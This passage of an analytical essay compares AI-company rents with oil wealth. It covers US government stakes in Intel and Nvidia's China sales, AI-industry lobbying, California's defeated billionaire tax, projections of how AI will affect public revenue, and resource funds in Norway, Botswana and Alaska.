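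The speed at which rivals catch up is better evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose an open-weight model costs 1 dollar to run for a task, and a closed model costs the same but does work worth 2 dollars more to the customer. The closed model's developer can charge up to 3 dollars and keep 2. If an open-weight model does the task equally well four months later, the developer loses those 2 dollars unless it has something better to sell. To keep earning this rent, it must keep paying for new models.

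Two things could change this. Companies could stop releasing open-weight models, or governments could forbid them to. A four-month lead would also matter far more if AI systems did most AI research, since the leader could use the time to pull further ahead. The comparison with oil depends heavily on this second possibility.

A model is also easy to steal, because it is a file that someone can copy. But a thief, or a government that seized the file, would have only the current version. To stay at the frontier, either would also need the researchers, who can resign.

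Applications have the least in common with oil. A small team can build one on someone else's model, and another team can imitate it. The exceptions are companies that already had hundreds of millions of users. If Microsoft adds AI to software that most offices already use, it can charge for the addition without having the best model. That rent comes from customers' reluctance to switch, and it existed before AI.

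### How a strong position in one business spreads

These businesses are becoming harder to separate. By July 2026 Nvidia held 99 billion dollars of equity investments, many of them in companies that buy its chips or rent computing from those that do. In August it agreed to guarantee up to 105 billion dollars of payments on 20-year leases for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will use. The buildings will house almost only Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia is using its chip profits to secure future customers, but it is also taking on their risks. If demand for AI disappointed, it could lose both sales and investments.

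Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how AI companies could become powerful enough to pressure whole countries. Governments want growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they give AI companies lighter rules than other businesses. This helps AI companies buy up energy suppliers, logistics firms and others. Because AI matters to defence, the state then draws the companies into its security apparatus. Eventually the companies could put pressure on a country by cutting off access to their services, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

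He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic, and says it depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up. Present evidence suggests that they catch up quickly in models and slowly in chips. AI therefore invites a contest more for chips, electricity and permission to sell than for the models themselves.

### Washington's stake in Intel

An ordinary tax on AI companies is not part of a contest for ownership, because it applies a published rule to every company in the same position. Officials come much closer to what Auty means by capture when they single out a company and use a power granted for another purpose to obtain shares or payments from it.

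The US government's stake in Intel is the clearest example. Intel is an American chipmaker that fell far behind Nvidia in AI. The Biden administration had awarded it billions of dollars in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chip production back to the United States, but the Trump administration held back most of the money. On 7 August 2025, President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. On 22 August, Intel agreed to give the government shares in return for $8.9 billion, nearly all of which the government had already awarded or promised to the company.

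Court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit describe the pressure on Intel. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (WIRED, quoted in Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Minutes of a board meeting record that the directors found the proposed terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and obtained better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A court hearing was set for 10 December 2026.

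To get its shares in Intel, the government gave up much of its assurance that the company would build what its grants were for, though Trump wrote that the United States had paid nothing for the shares. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, explains that the original grants depended on milestones, such as finishing a factory. The agreement dropped those conditions on 5.7 billion dollars, which Intel received at once.

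The stake has been a very good investment. It consists of 433.3 million shares at a purchase price of 20.47 dollars each, including some that Intel hands over only as it receives further payments. Finanzen.at's investment column *Got $1,000?* (2026) reports that the shares were worth 43.9 billion dollars by September 2026, and also counts government stakes in at least 30 companies since June 2025. But the government receives revenue from the gain only if it sells shares or Intel pays dividends, and the whole stake is worth less than one per cent of annual federal spending.

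The deal gives the government less formal control than its size suggests, because the Commerce Department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. Its informal influence may be greater. When Intel planned to sell 20 billion dollars of new shares in August 2026, its chief executive contacted the commerce secretary, who approved the plan, according to a Semafor report cited in Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*. A shareholder with under a tenth of the votes does not normally get to approve such a plan.

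### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The government's claim on Nvidia's income is better known but has produced much less. In August 2025 officials said they would let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief said later that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving this share but had published no regulation. Nvidia sold about 60 million dollars' worth of H20 chips under the new licences, so 15 per cent would have been about 9 million dollars.

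In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that new rules in January allowed the sales if a laboratory in the United States tested the chips first, and that a proclamation imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips passing through the country. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for testing made them imports subject to the tariff.

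Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says this route was a way around the law. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 act forbids fees for export licence applications. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, Meeks said that Trump had first asked for half of Nvidia's profits on the H200 sales and that the company's chief lawyer had objected. This account is an opponent's summary of testimony given behind closed doors, but the sequence of announcements supports his main point, because the president named the government's share weeks before any tariff existed.

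The sums are small. Shipments of these chips to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or less than 890 million dollars. If the tariff applied to the full selling price, it would have raised at most about 220 million dollars. Nvidia recorded about 11.8 billion dollars of ordinary income tax in the same quarter, over fifty times as much, though it owed some of that to other governments. China's government had restricted purchases, so American licences did not guarantee sales. In November, 24 Chasa's *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа за китайски компании* carried a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

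The arrangement still matters as a method of raising revenue. An export ban creates rent by regulation, much as import licences do in Auty's theory. The ban makes permission to sell in China valuable, and the government can then charge for it. The ban may have a sound security purpose, but once officials can sell exemptions, they have a reason to base its limits on what companies will pay.

Where the money goes matters too. Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides how to spend it. Nvidia also gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom, a project of the president's. Meeks says the H200 deal followed about a month later, though he gave no evidence that the gift was a condition of the deal. Per dollar, such a gift may do more than a tariff to free a leader from his legislature, because he can use it without a vote.

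### Control without ownership

In November 2026 the White House showed it could influence Nvidia without relying on ownership. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, had resigned as chief executive over a relationship that raised security concerns. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but on 23 November it reinstated him. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do".

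Mollman (2026) reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the board said input from senior officials had left it confident there was no national security risk. The share price rose by over 30 per cent that day, which suggests that investors also wanted Huang back, so the directors might have changed their minds anyway. But a company that needs export licences has good reason to listen to the government that issues them.

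The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was also about control. Early in 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, and Anthropic sued.

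Neither side was trying to capture the other's income, so this was not a contest for ownership in Auty's sense. It began as an ordinary disagreement between a customer and a supplier. The department was free to buy elsewhere, but it went further and used a security power to punish the refusal. The case bears on the premise that AI could replace soldiers who might disobey, because a private supplier can disobey too. A supplier's refusal is a weaker safeguard than a soldier's, since one government order or one competitor with fewer objections can bypass it, and the company answers to its owners, not the public.

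In a milder case, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and the Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". Because it is voluntary and transfers neither income nor shares, it is best described as weak regulation.

### Election money and California's vote on a billionaire tax

AI companies and their investors are also trying to influence who makes the rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

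This lobbying becomes part of a contest for rent when a company seeks rules that would keep out its competitors. AI companies are funding opposite sides, which is mildly reassuring because Auty credits competing interest groups with preventing capture. But these companies may still want the same tax policy, even if they disagree about safety rules.

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than 1 billion dollars, about 200 people. It covered fortunes of every kind, but many of the largest came from companies that now lead in AI. Billionaires spent 378 million dollars against it, including 102 million from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, while its supporters raised 33.5 million. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire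 tax* (2026).

Spending on this scale can make sense for a single donor. Someone worth 10 billion dollars would have owed roughly 500 million, so a gift of 5 million would pay for itself if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by more than one percentage point. A voter who hoped for slightly better health care had no comparable reason to give.

The owners also had influence because they could leave. According to a Stanford study cited by CBS News, departing billionaires, including Brin, had already removed about 540 billion dollars from potential taxation, 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth. The study estimated that the tax would likely raise about 30 billion dollars, while supporters estimated 100 billion. Other economists, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, supported the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, partly because he thought it would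 drive rich taxpayers away. Bates and Lien's model predicts this kind of response to taxpayers who can leave.

The defeat of Proposition 40 is good evidence that rich owners can defend themselves, but weak evidence that they can buy any outcome they like. Large parts of the Democratic coalition, including the main teachers' union, also opposed the tax. Its opponents backed Propositions 41 and 42 as well, which would have blocked it in different ways. KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* reports that voters rejected Proposition 41 and narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bars the state from taxing people's financial assets unless voters reverse it. In the same election, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above 371,000 dollars. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* reports that voters in Washington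 state upheld a tax on incomes over 1 million dollars.

Proposition 40 was an attempt at ordinary taxation, since it set one rule for everyone above a threshold. The campaign against it was lobbying. The permanent ban on taxing assets comes closest to oligarchy, because rich people paid for a rule that protects their wealth. Some owners could pay a wealth tax and still control their companies. Before the vote, for example, Meta announced a plan for new shares that would let its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sell up to half his financial stake and keep his voting control.

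### Gulf states as owners

Gulf governments have entered AI mostly by investing in it. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was one of the four initial equity investors in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. In October 2025 MGX joined a group including Nvidia, Microsoft and the investment firm BlackRock that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, in a deal worth about 40 billion dollars.

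Buying shares at the market price is investment, and no owner is forced to sell. The political effect may be greater in Abu Dhabi than in the United States. Dividends from American AI companies fit Beblawi's account of a rentier state's income even better than oil revenue does. A monarchy that received enough of them could run out of oil and still not need its citizens' taxes. But it would depend on the US government, which can block the sale of chips to Gulf data centres and freeze foreign investors' assets in the United States.

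### Capture in both directions

Where the state owns the oil, the rent reaches the treasury first, and factions compete for the offices that control it. But AI income reaches private shareholders first. Officials who want a share must get it from companies, and owners who want to keep it must influence officials. Companies can therefore capture the state, and the state can capture companies.

Suppose AI companies earn a rent of 100, of which existing law gives the state 20. If an official can withhold licences worth 30 to the companies, the companies gain by paying him anything less than 30 for them. If voters are considering a new tax of 30, the companies gain by spending anything less than 30 to stop it. Officials have more power in the first case and owners in the second, but in both the companies spend money on politics that they could have spent on production.

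The two sides can also make a deal. If an official grants a favoured company protection worth 30 in return for shares or political support worth 10, the company gains 20 and the official gains 10, while competitors and customers bear the cost. Such a deal is hard to classify as capture by either side. Intel gave up shares but received money free of conditions, and the Commerce Department's lawyer told it to consider what a friendly administration could do for it, including with customers. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a commentary hostile to the deal, warns that government stakes in some companies put their competitors at a disadvantage.

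Governments may also tolerate powerful companies because they are those companies' customers. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who argues that officials who rely on surveillance and security systems supplied by technology companies are reluctant to reveal how those systems work. Trade-secret laws also protect the companies from public scrutiny. The more of a state's work its suppliers do, the harder they are for officials to regulate, even without bribes or campaign donations.

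Unlike Russia's oil owners, American companies can protect themselves by suing in courts the president does not control, as Anthropic has done. Boards that have chosen to cooperate with the government are less likely to sue, and in the Intel case a shareholder sued instead. The same shareholder has sued Nvidia's directors over the China payments, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*. Nvidia's lawyers respond that the company only agreed to follow federal regulations.

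Jones Luong and Weinthal's argument about private oil owners implies that AI companies should want clear, general laws, which would protect them from demands like the one Intel faced. But a company that expects to be singled out for favours rather than punishment has more to gain from keeping the rules vague.

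## What AI does to public revenue

Most AI income goes first to private shareholders, so a state that wants to live on it has to tax it. One prediction is that AI will reduce public revenue by shrinking the wages that supply most taxes. The opposite prediction is that AI will increase revenue by giving the state income that citizens cannot withhold. Only in the second case would the state resemble a rentier state. In the first, the government would need its remaining taxpayers more than before, so the theory of the tax bargain implies that it would listen to them more.

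### Wages, profits and growth

Suppose a country has a national income of 100. Wages are 60, which the state taxes at 30 per cent, and profits are 40, which it taxes at 15 per cent. The state collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits, so its revenue is 24. The first row of the table shows this starting point, and the other rows show what happens when income moves from wages to profits.

| National income | Wages | Profits | Tax rate on profits | Revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
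|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 15% | 24 | 75% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 15% | 22.5 | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 15% | 16.5 | 18% |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 15% | 33 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 23.3% | 24 | 12.5% |

If wages fall to 50, the state loses a sixteenth of its revenue and still gets most of it from workers. If they fall to 10, it loses nearly a third, and workers supply only 18 per cent of what is left. If national income also doubles, revenue rises to 33, above the original 24, but wages still supply 18 per cent. Growth can therefore determine whether AI lowers or raises public revenue, but it does not restore the state's dependence on workers.

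A state without growth could restore its revenue to 24 by taxing profits at about 23 per cent, but wages would then supply only an eighth of that revenue. Making up the shortfall this way would therefore bring the country closer to being a rentier state.

Workers' share of revenue can fall without making them poorer. If national income rose sixfold and wages made up a tenth of it, workers would earn 60 in total, as they did at the start, but would supply only 18 per cent of revenue. Fiscal dependence on workers is smaller than the share of revenue from wages, because employers usually deduct tax before paying them. If workers could withhold a third of their tax, fiscal dependence on them would fall from 25 per cent in the first row to 6 per cent in the third.

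Both predictions could come true at once in different countries. Suppose a country has no AI companies, and its employers replace half their workers with AI services from abroad. Wages fall from 60 to 30, and the other 30 goes to foreign companies. The government's revenue falls from 24 to 15, while the country where those companies report their profits has more to tax. Windfall Trust's advocacy paper *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues that the vast majority of countries should worry about losing their tax base this way, and proposes a worldwide corporate tax with higher rates for the most profitable companies.

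### American tax receipts in 2026

The US government's corporate tax receipts fell by about 70 billion dollars, or 16 per cent, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Money Talks News' *Companies Earn More, Pay Less Tax* takes this figure from preliminary estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget, and adds that corporate profits kept rising. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. The CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) attributed an earlier fall in receipts to these larger deductions. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, names spending on AI as a big reason for the decline. Falling wages did not cause it.

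Part of the loss is only a delay. A company that buys servers for 10 million dollars now saves 2.1 million in tax at once, but it has nothing left to deduct for those servers in later years. The state's annual loss would eventually disappear if the company spent the same amount every year, but would continue if its spending kept growing. Suppose the old rule spread each deduction evenly over five years. A company that increased its spending by half every year would deduct almost twice as much under the new rule as under the old one, for as long as that growth lasted.

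The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that corporate tax receipts fell to 197 billion dollars in the seven months from October to April, from 255 billion in the same months a year earlier, while individual income taxes and payroll taxes each rose by 5 per cent. Corporate taxes therefore fell from about 8 to 6 per cent of federal receipts. So far, the federal government has come to rely less on companies during the AI boom, the opposite of what the rentier comparison predicts.

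Employment data also show little sign of AI replacing workers en masse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's August study, described earlier, found no widespread displacement, although young people in the most exposed jobs had fallen behind their peers. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports immediate deductions for investment, likewise sees no evidence of massive disruption and only a weak case that AI is the main cause of slower entry-level hiring.

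Tax receipts are a rough check on these findings. Taxes withheld from pay and similar income rose by 3 per cent over the same seven months, which would be hard to explain if employers had already replaced a large part of the workforce. But this figure is not adjusted for inflation, and receipts would be slow to show a problem that began with young people, because graduates who cannot find a first job would have paid little tax in it anyway.

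### What growth might bring in

In *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, Riedl (2026) rejects the claim by some AI industry leaders that Washington will receive large amounts of new tax revenue. Estimates by the Budget Lab at Yale University support her scepticism. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that if AI raised growth only slightly, federal revenue in 2030 would barely change. If GDP grew by 3.3 per cent a year while labour's share of income fell, revenue would be 216 billion dollars higher, about a tenth of the deficit that the CBO projects for that year. According to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*, rapid growth adds roughly half as much revenue when more of the income goes to capital.

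Official tax rates do not fully explain this difference. The top federal rate on wages is 37 per cent, while companies pay 21 per cent on profits and shareholders pay up to 23.8 per cent on long-term gains. A dollar of profit taxed in full at both levels would lose almost 40 cents, compared with 37 cents for a dollar of wages taxed at the top rate. But shareholders can postpone the tax on gains until they sell, and they often hold shares in retirement accounts or charitable funds that pay little or no tax. Companies also deduct the cost of investment.

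*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates a tax rate of about 15 per cent on the extra capital income that AI might generate, after allowing for such deductions and delays and for some evasion. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 per cent on all their income.

Dynan and colleagues use these rates to estimate how AI would affect federal debt, which the CBO expects to rise from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP over thirty years. In their mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and raises all incomes in proportion, and debt ends up 39 percentage points lower than the CBO projects. If the extra income goes only to the richest fifth, who pay higher tax rates, debt ends up 49 points lower.

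In their most extreme scenario, AI adds a full percentage point to annual productivity growth, some workers permanently lose their jobs, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. Debt is 49 points lower, the same as in the scenario where growth rises half as much and the richest fifth gain both wages and profits, because the lower tax on capital cancels out the benefit of faster growth. If the rich received the gains partly as wages, debt would be 94 points lower. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that debt falls most when income shifts from labour to capital, but in the paper's estimates that scenario only ties with the slower-growing one.

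Little of this improvement resembles an oil windfall. In the mildest scenario, about 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Pensions are one reason. Payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages, so the government would save money as pensioners fell further behind workers. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let all such gaps widen, since many kinds of spending have kept pace with the economy in the past.

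Even in the most extreme of these scenarios, the state still depends on workers for most of its revenue. After thirty years, GDP is 35 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. If all of that increase went to profits in the hypothetical country above, national income would be 135, with wages still at 60 and profits at 75. Revenue would be about 29, with 62 per cent of it coming from wages. Budget forecasters are therefore mostly studying economies very different from the one Drago and Laine have in mind.

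In a simpler calculation, published in October 2026 and republished by the Hindustan Times, The Economist estimated how tax revenue would change if the labour share fell by ten percentage points. Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, would lose little. Italy would lose the most among the big countries, and its deficit could more than double as a share of GDP. France and Germany would be close behind, while the United States would have a smaller but still significant loss.

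The revenue loss depends on the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. In the invented country that gap is 15 points, so moving 10 units of national income from wages to profits costs the state 1.5 units. Italy's estimated loss of 90 billion dollars a year is about 3 per cent of its GDP, which implies a gap roughly twice as wide. The Italian state would also need another 200 billion dollars a year to replace the lost earnings of displaced workers.

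This calculation assumes the ten-point fall rather than predicts it. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that AI will not reduce the labour share enough to destroy the tax base, and that moving taxes from labour to capital could slow investment. The long stability of the American labour share supports the first claim, unless AI proves able to replace people in nearly all kinds of work.

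### Taxing consumption, then taxing AI

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what a government should tax if AI replaces people on that scale. They begin with the limits of taxing wages. In their model, a tax on wages can raise at most a share (1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)) of output, where *α* is capital's share of national income and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work when they keep less of their pay.

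With *ε* at 0.5 and capital receiving 40 per cent of income, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 per cent of output. If capital receives 90 per cent, the most it can raise is less than 10 per cent of output, at a tax rate of about 95 per cent. American governments collect about 25 per cent of GDP from all their taxes, so taxing wages could no longer pay for a state of that size.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption in the first stage of their account, when workers matter less but people still consume most of what the economy produces. With a 25 per cent tax added to prices, someone who earns 100 can buy goods worth 80 and pays 20 in tax, the same as with a 20 per cent wage tax. But people who live on wealth they already own also pay the consumption tax. A steady rate doesn't encourage them to spend now instead of later, whereas a tax on ordinary investment returns discourages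 saving. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent could replace all American taxes.

In the second stage, consumption is no longer a large enough tax base. A few owners of AI might buy everything they want and reinvest the rest, or AI systems might use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. Consumption would then be a small share of the economy's output. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly, and treat the choice of rate as a tradeoff between collecting revenue now and leaving more capital to grow.

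Suppose AI capital worth 1,000 grows to 1,200 in a year, after the AI systems have used what they want. If the state takes 200, it can collect the same amount every year, but the capital never grows. If it takes 4 per cent each year instead, it collects only 48 in the first year, but the remaining capital keeps growing, and from the twelfth year the tax brings in more than 200 a year. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 per cent. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 per cent, so the model is only a rough guide to the best rate.

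According to a note to Korinek (2026), a Brookings article based on the paper, Korinek held an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis. By October, The Economist was describing him as "of Anthropic". AI companies would benefit from his and Lockwood's advice not to tax computing equipment in the first stage. But the advice follows from a standard 1971 result in economics, and the second stage would tax AI capital directly.

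A more serious limitation for the political argument is that the model assumes a government that wants to maximise people's welfare and gives them everything it harvests. The political resource curse calls this assumption into question. A state that funded itself with an annual share of AI capital would have income that didn't depend on its citizens' work or spending, which would make it closer to a rentier state than any government in the forecasts for the next thirty years.

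### Taxes that people pay out of state transfers

Consumption taxes may not keep a state dependent on its citizens for revenue, even though everyone has to buy things. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the state returns revenue to people as equal payments. If most citizens lived on such payments, much of the tax would come out of money the state had just given them.

Suppose a government collects 40 from AI companies and pays 30 to its citizens, who spend all of it. A consumption tax takes a fifth of what they spend, or 6. The government's accounts then show revenue of 46, with 13 per cent from citizens. But the government could abolish the tax and pay citizens 24, leaving everyone in the same position. If citizens protested by leaving half their money unspent, the tax would bring in 3 less, and the government could cut the next payment by 3. Taxes that people pay out of state transfers therefore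 do not make the government more fiscally dependent on them, although official statistics would count these taxes as revenue from citizens.

People with houses, savings or shares would be in a different position, because the state would be taxing money it had not given them. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without wages, a steady consumption tax works like a tax on the wealth that people own at the start. The wealthiest people would be the ones who could withhold this tax, for example by moving abroad and spending their money there. As the tax rate rises in the model, consumption becomes more equal, until almost all of it comes from the state's payments. Citizens would then be neither poor nor unequal, but they would all depend on the government to keep paying them.

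People who see a tax of this kind on every receipt might still watch their government more closely. In Paler's Indonesian experiment, even a pretend tax made people slightly more willing to monitor the district budget. But people would also need some way to act on what they saw, such as a vote. Pensioners in many countries pay value-added tax out of their state pensions, but their political influence comes from their votes.

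### When a few companies pay the taxes

AI is still too small an industry to support a large state. The Economist estimates that American consumers and businesses spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI models, compared with a total wage bill of $16 trillion. A 10 per cent tax on that spending would raise at most $70 billion, about equal to the fall in corporate tax receipts in fiscal 2026. If the industry grew enough to fund most of the government's work, the government would depend on the industry's owners more than on any other taxpayers.

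A tax on a few AI companies would restore the tax bargain in roughly its early English form, in which the crown answered to large taxpayers and most people had no vote. Companies would also find it easier to bargain than citizens do, because a large company can act alone, while a citizen who refuses to pay needs many others to join in. At the pace of its July quarter, Nvidia would record about $47 billion of income tax a year. That equals an eighth of all federal corporate tax receipts in fiscal 2026, though Nvidia owes some of it to other governments.

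Companies can reduce the tax they pay in a country without leaving it. According to a letter from seven Democratic senators, cited by Money Talks News, Meta has told the tax authorities that its AI data centres are experimental "pilot models" that qualify for a research credit. Meta used this credit to cut its federal tax by $6.6 billion between 2023 and 2025, although the senators do not know how much of that came from data centres.

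Large AI investors also benefit heavily from current tax law. Common Dreams' *Largest US Corporations Paid Lowest-Ever Tax Rate in 2025* (2026) reports on a study of 706 companies by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a critic of the recent tax cuts. These companies paid 10.4 per cent of their American profits in federal income tax, 198 billion dollars less than they would have paid at the official rate of 21 per cent. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta accounted for about 69 billion of that difference. These four companies now have a strong reason to defend the law, though this does not show that they used their money to get it passed, since Congress did not design the 2025 investment deductions specifically for AI. Dynan and colleagues expect owners of capital to gain political power if their share of income rises greatly, and they note that a narrow majority in Congress can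 lower a tax rate again.

Ireland is an example of such reliance in a democracy. In 2023 about a quarter of its tax revenue came from corporation tax, and ten companies paid roughly half of the corporation tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to 13 billion euros in unpaid tax from Apple, around 2,700 euros for each resident. The Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled against Ireland and Apple. The government said that it had given Apple no special treatment and was defending its right to set its own taxes. But it also had good reason to reassure the other companies its budget depended on.

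Irish voters could still replace the government throughout the dispute, and most of the state's tax revenue still came from sources other than corporation tax. The companies had the most influence over their own taxes, but even that influence was limited. In 2021, after most other countries had agreed to a minimum rate, Ireland gave up its long-standing 12.5 per cent rate for large multinationals and accepted a minimum of 15 per cent. The agreement left those companies with less to gain by moving elsewhere.

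## Ways to share the income, and whether they keep governments accountable

Taxing AI companies raises money but doesn't determine who controls it afterwards. A way of sharing the income should therefore both spread the money and leave citizens able to hold the government to account. Qatar shares its income with its citizens but doesn't give them that ability. Governments with oil and diamonds have tried several other arrangements, and many proposals for AI are based partly on them.

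### Norway's fund and its spending rule

Norway's government takes most of the rent from its oil through a 78 per cent tax on oil companies' profits and through its own shares in the fields. It puts the money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that buys shares, bonds and property abroad. The fund held more than 1.7 trillion dollars, over 300,000 dollars for each Norwegian, when Drago and Laine wrote in April 2025, and it passed 2 trillion later that year.

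Parliament decides each year how much to withdraw. Under a guideline from 2001, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government now puts at 3 per cent. For a fund of 2 trillion dollars, that is 60 billion a year. The guideline protects the budget much better from the oil market than from the stock market. If a fall in the oil price cut one year's deposits by 30 billion, annual withdrawals would drop by only 0.9 billion. If share prices fell and the fund lost a fifth of its value, withdrawals would drop by 12 billion, though the government could spread the cut over several years.

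Norway passes both tests, but Norwegians' power over their government predates the fund. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry. He points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and an active press. The spending guideline is not a law, so Parliament could ignore it, but voters would notice. Norwegians also still pay for most of their government. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue, and much of the rest comes from ordinary taxes, including a 25 per cent value-added tax on most goods.

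Chad tried to adopt such rules without being a democracy. In return for the World Bank's help with an export pipeline, it passed a law in 1999 that reserved a tenth of its direct oil income for future generations and most of the rest for services such as schools and health. A committee that included civic groups had to approve the spending. Oil began to flow in 2003. By early 2006 President Idriss Déby faced a rebellion, and his government abolished the savings fund and added security to the list of approved spending. The World Bank suspended its loans but could not restore the original law, and it left the arrangement in 2008.

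### Botswana's diamonds

Soon after independence, Botswana's government took over mineral rights that had belonged to the tribes. President Seretse Khama's people, the Bangwato, gave up their claim to the country's first major diamond mine, which removed a possible source of conflict between tribes. The government and the company De Beers each own half of Debswana, which runs the main mines. With taxes and royalties included, the state receives about four fifths of the profits. For decades the government tried to spend mineral income only on lasting investments, including education, and to save the rest in its Pula Fund.

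Botswana built schools and clinics almost from nothing, but it still has one of the most unequal distributions of income in the world. Elections were free, but the same party won all of them for 58 years, so it was hard to judge whether voters could hold the government accountable. Then demand for natural diamonds slumped, partly because laboratories can now make diamonds cheaply. The economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2024, and in October of that year voters cut the ruling party from 38 seats to 4. The president conceded defeat. His successor's government inherited depleted savings, and in August 2025 it declared a public health emergency because hospitals were short of medicine.

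Botswana's savings ran down when diamonds stopped selling, but its elections kept working. Venezuela's rulers stayed in power even after they lost their income. Botswana never relied heavily on taxing ordinary citizens, so the tax bargain does not explain the difference. Its elections, like Norway's, began before its resource income did.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays part of its resource income to residents in cash. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature may invest this principal but not spend it. The constitution does not protect the fund's earnings, which have paid for a yearly dividend to nearly every resident since 1982.

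The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would apply the idea to AI, lists the dividend as 3,284 dollars in 2022, 1,312 in 2023, 1,702 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025. After inflation, the 2025 payment was the smallest in the programme's history. The fund has over 89 billion dollars in assets, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*.

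Alaska's politicians fight over the size of the dividend every year because the fund earnings that pay for it now also pay for much of the state government. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the dividend annually, like other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising payments under the old formula, which would have given each resident far more than 1,000 dollars in 2025. Legislators have mostly refused, since every 1,000 dollars per resident costs the state roughly 600 million dollars and competes with schools for funding.

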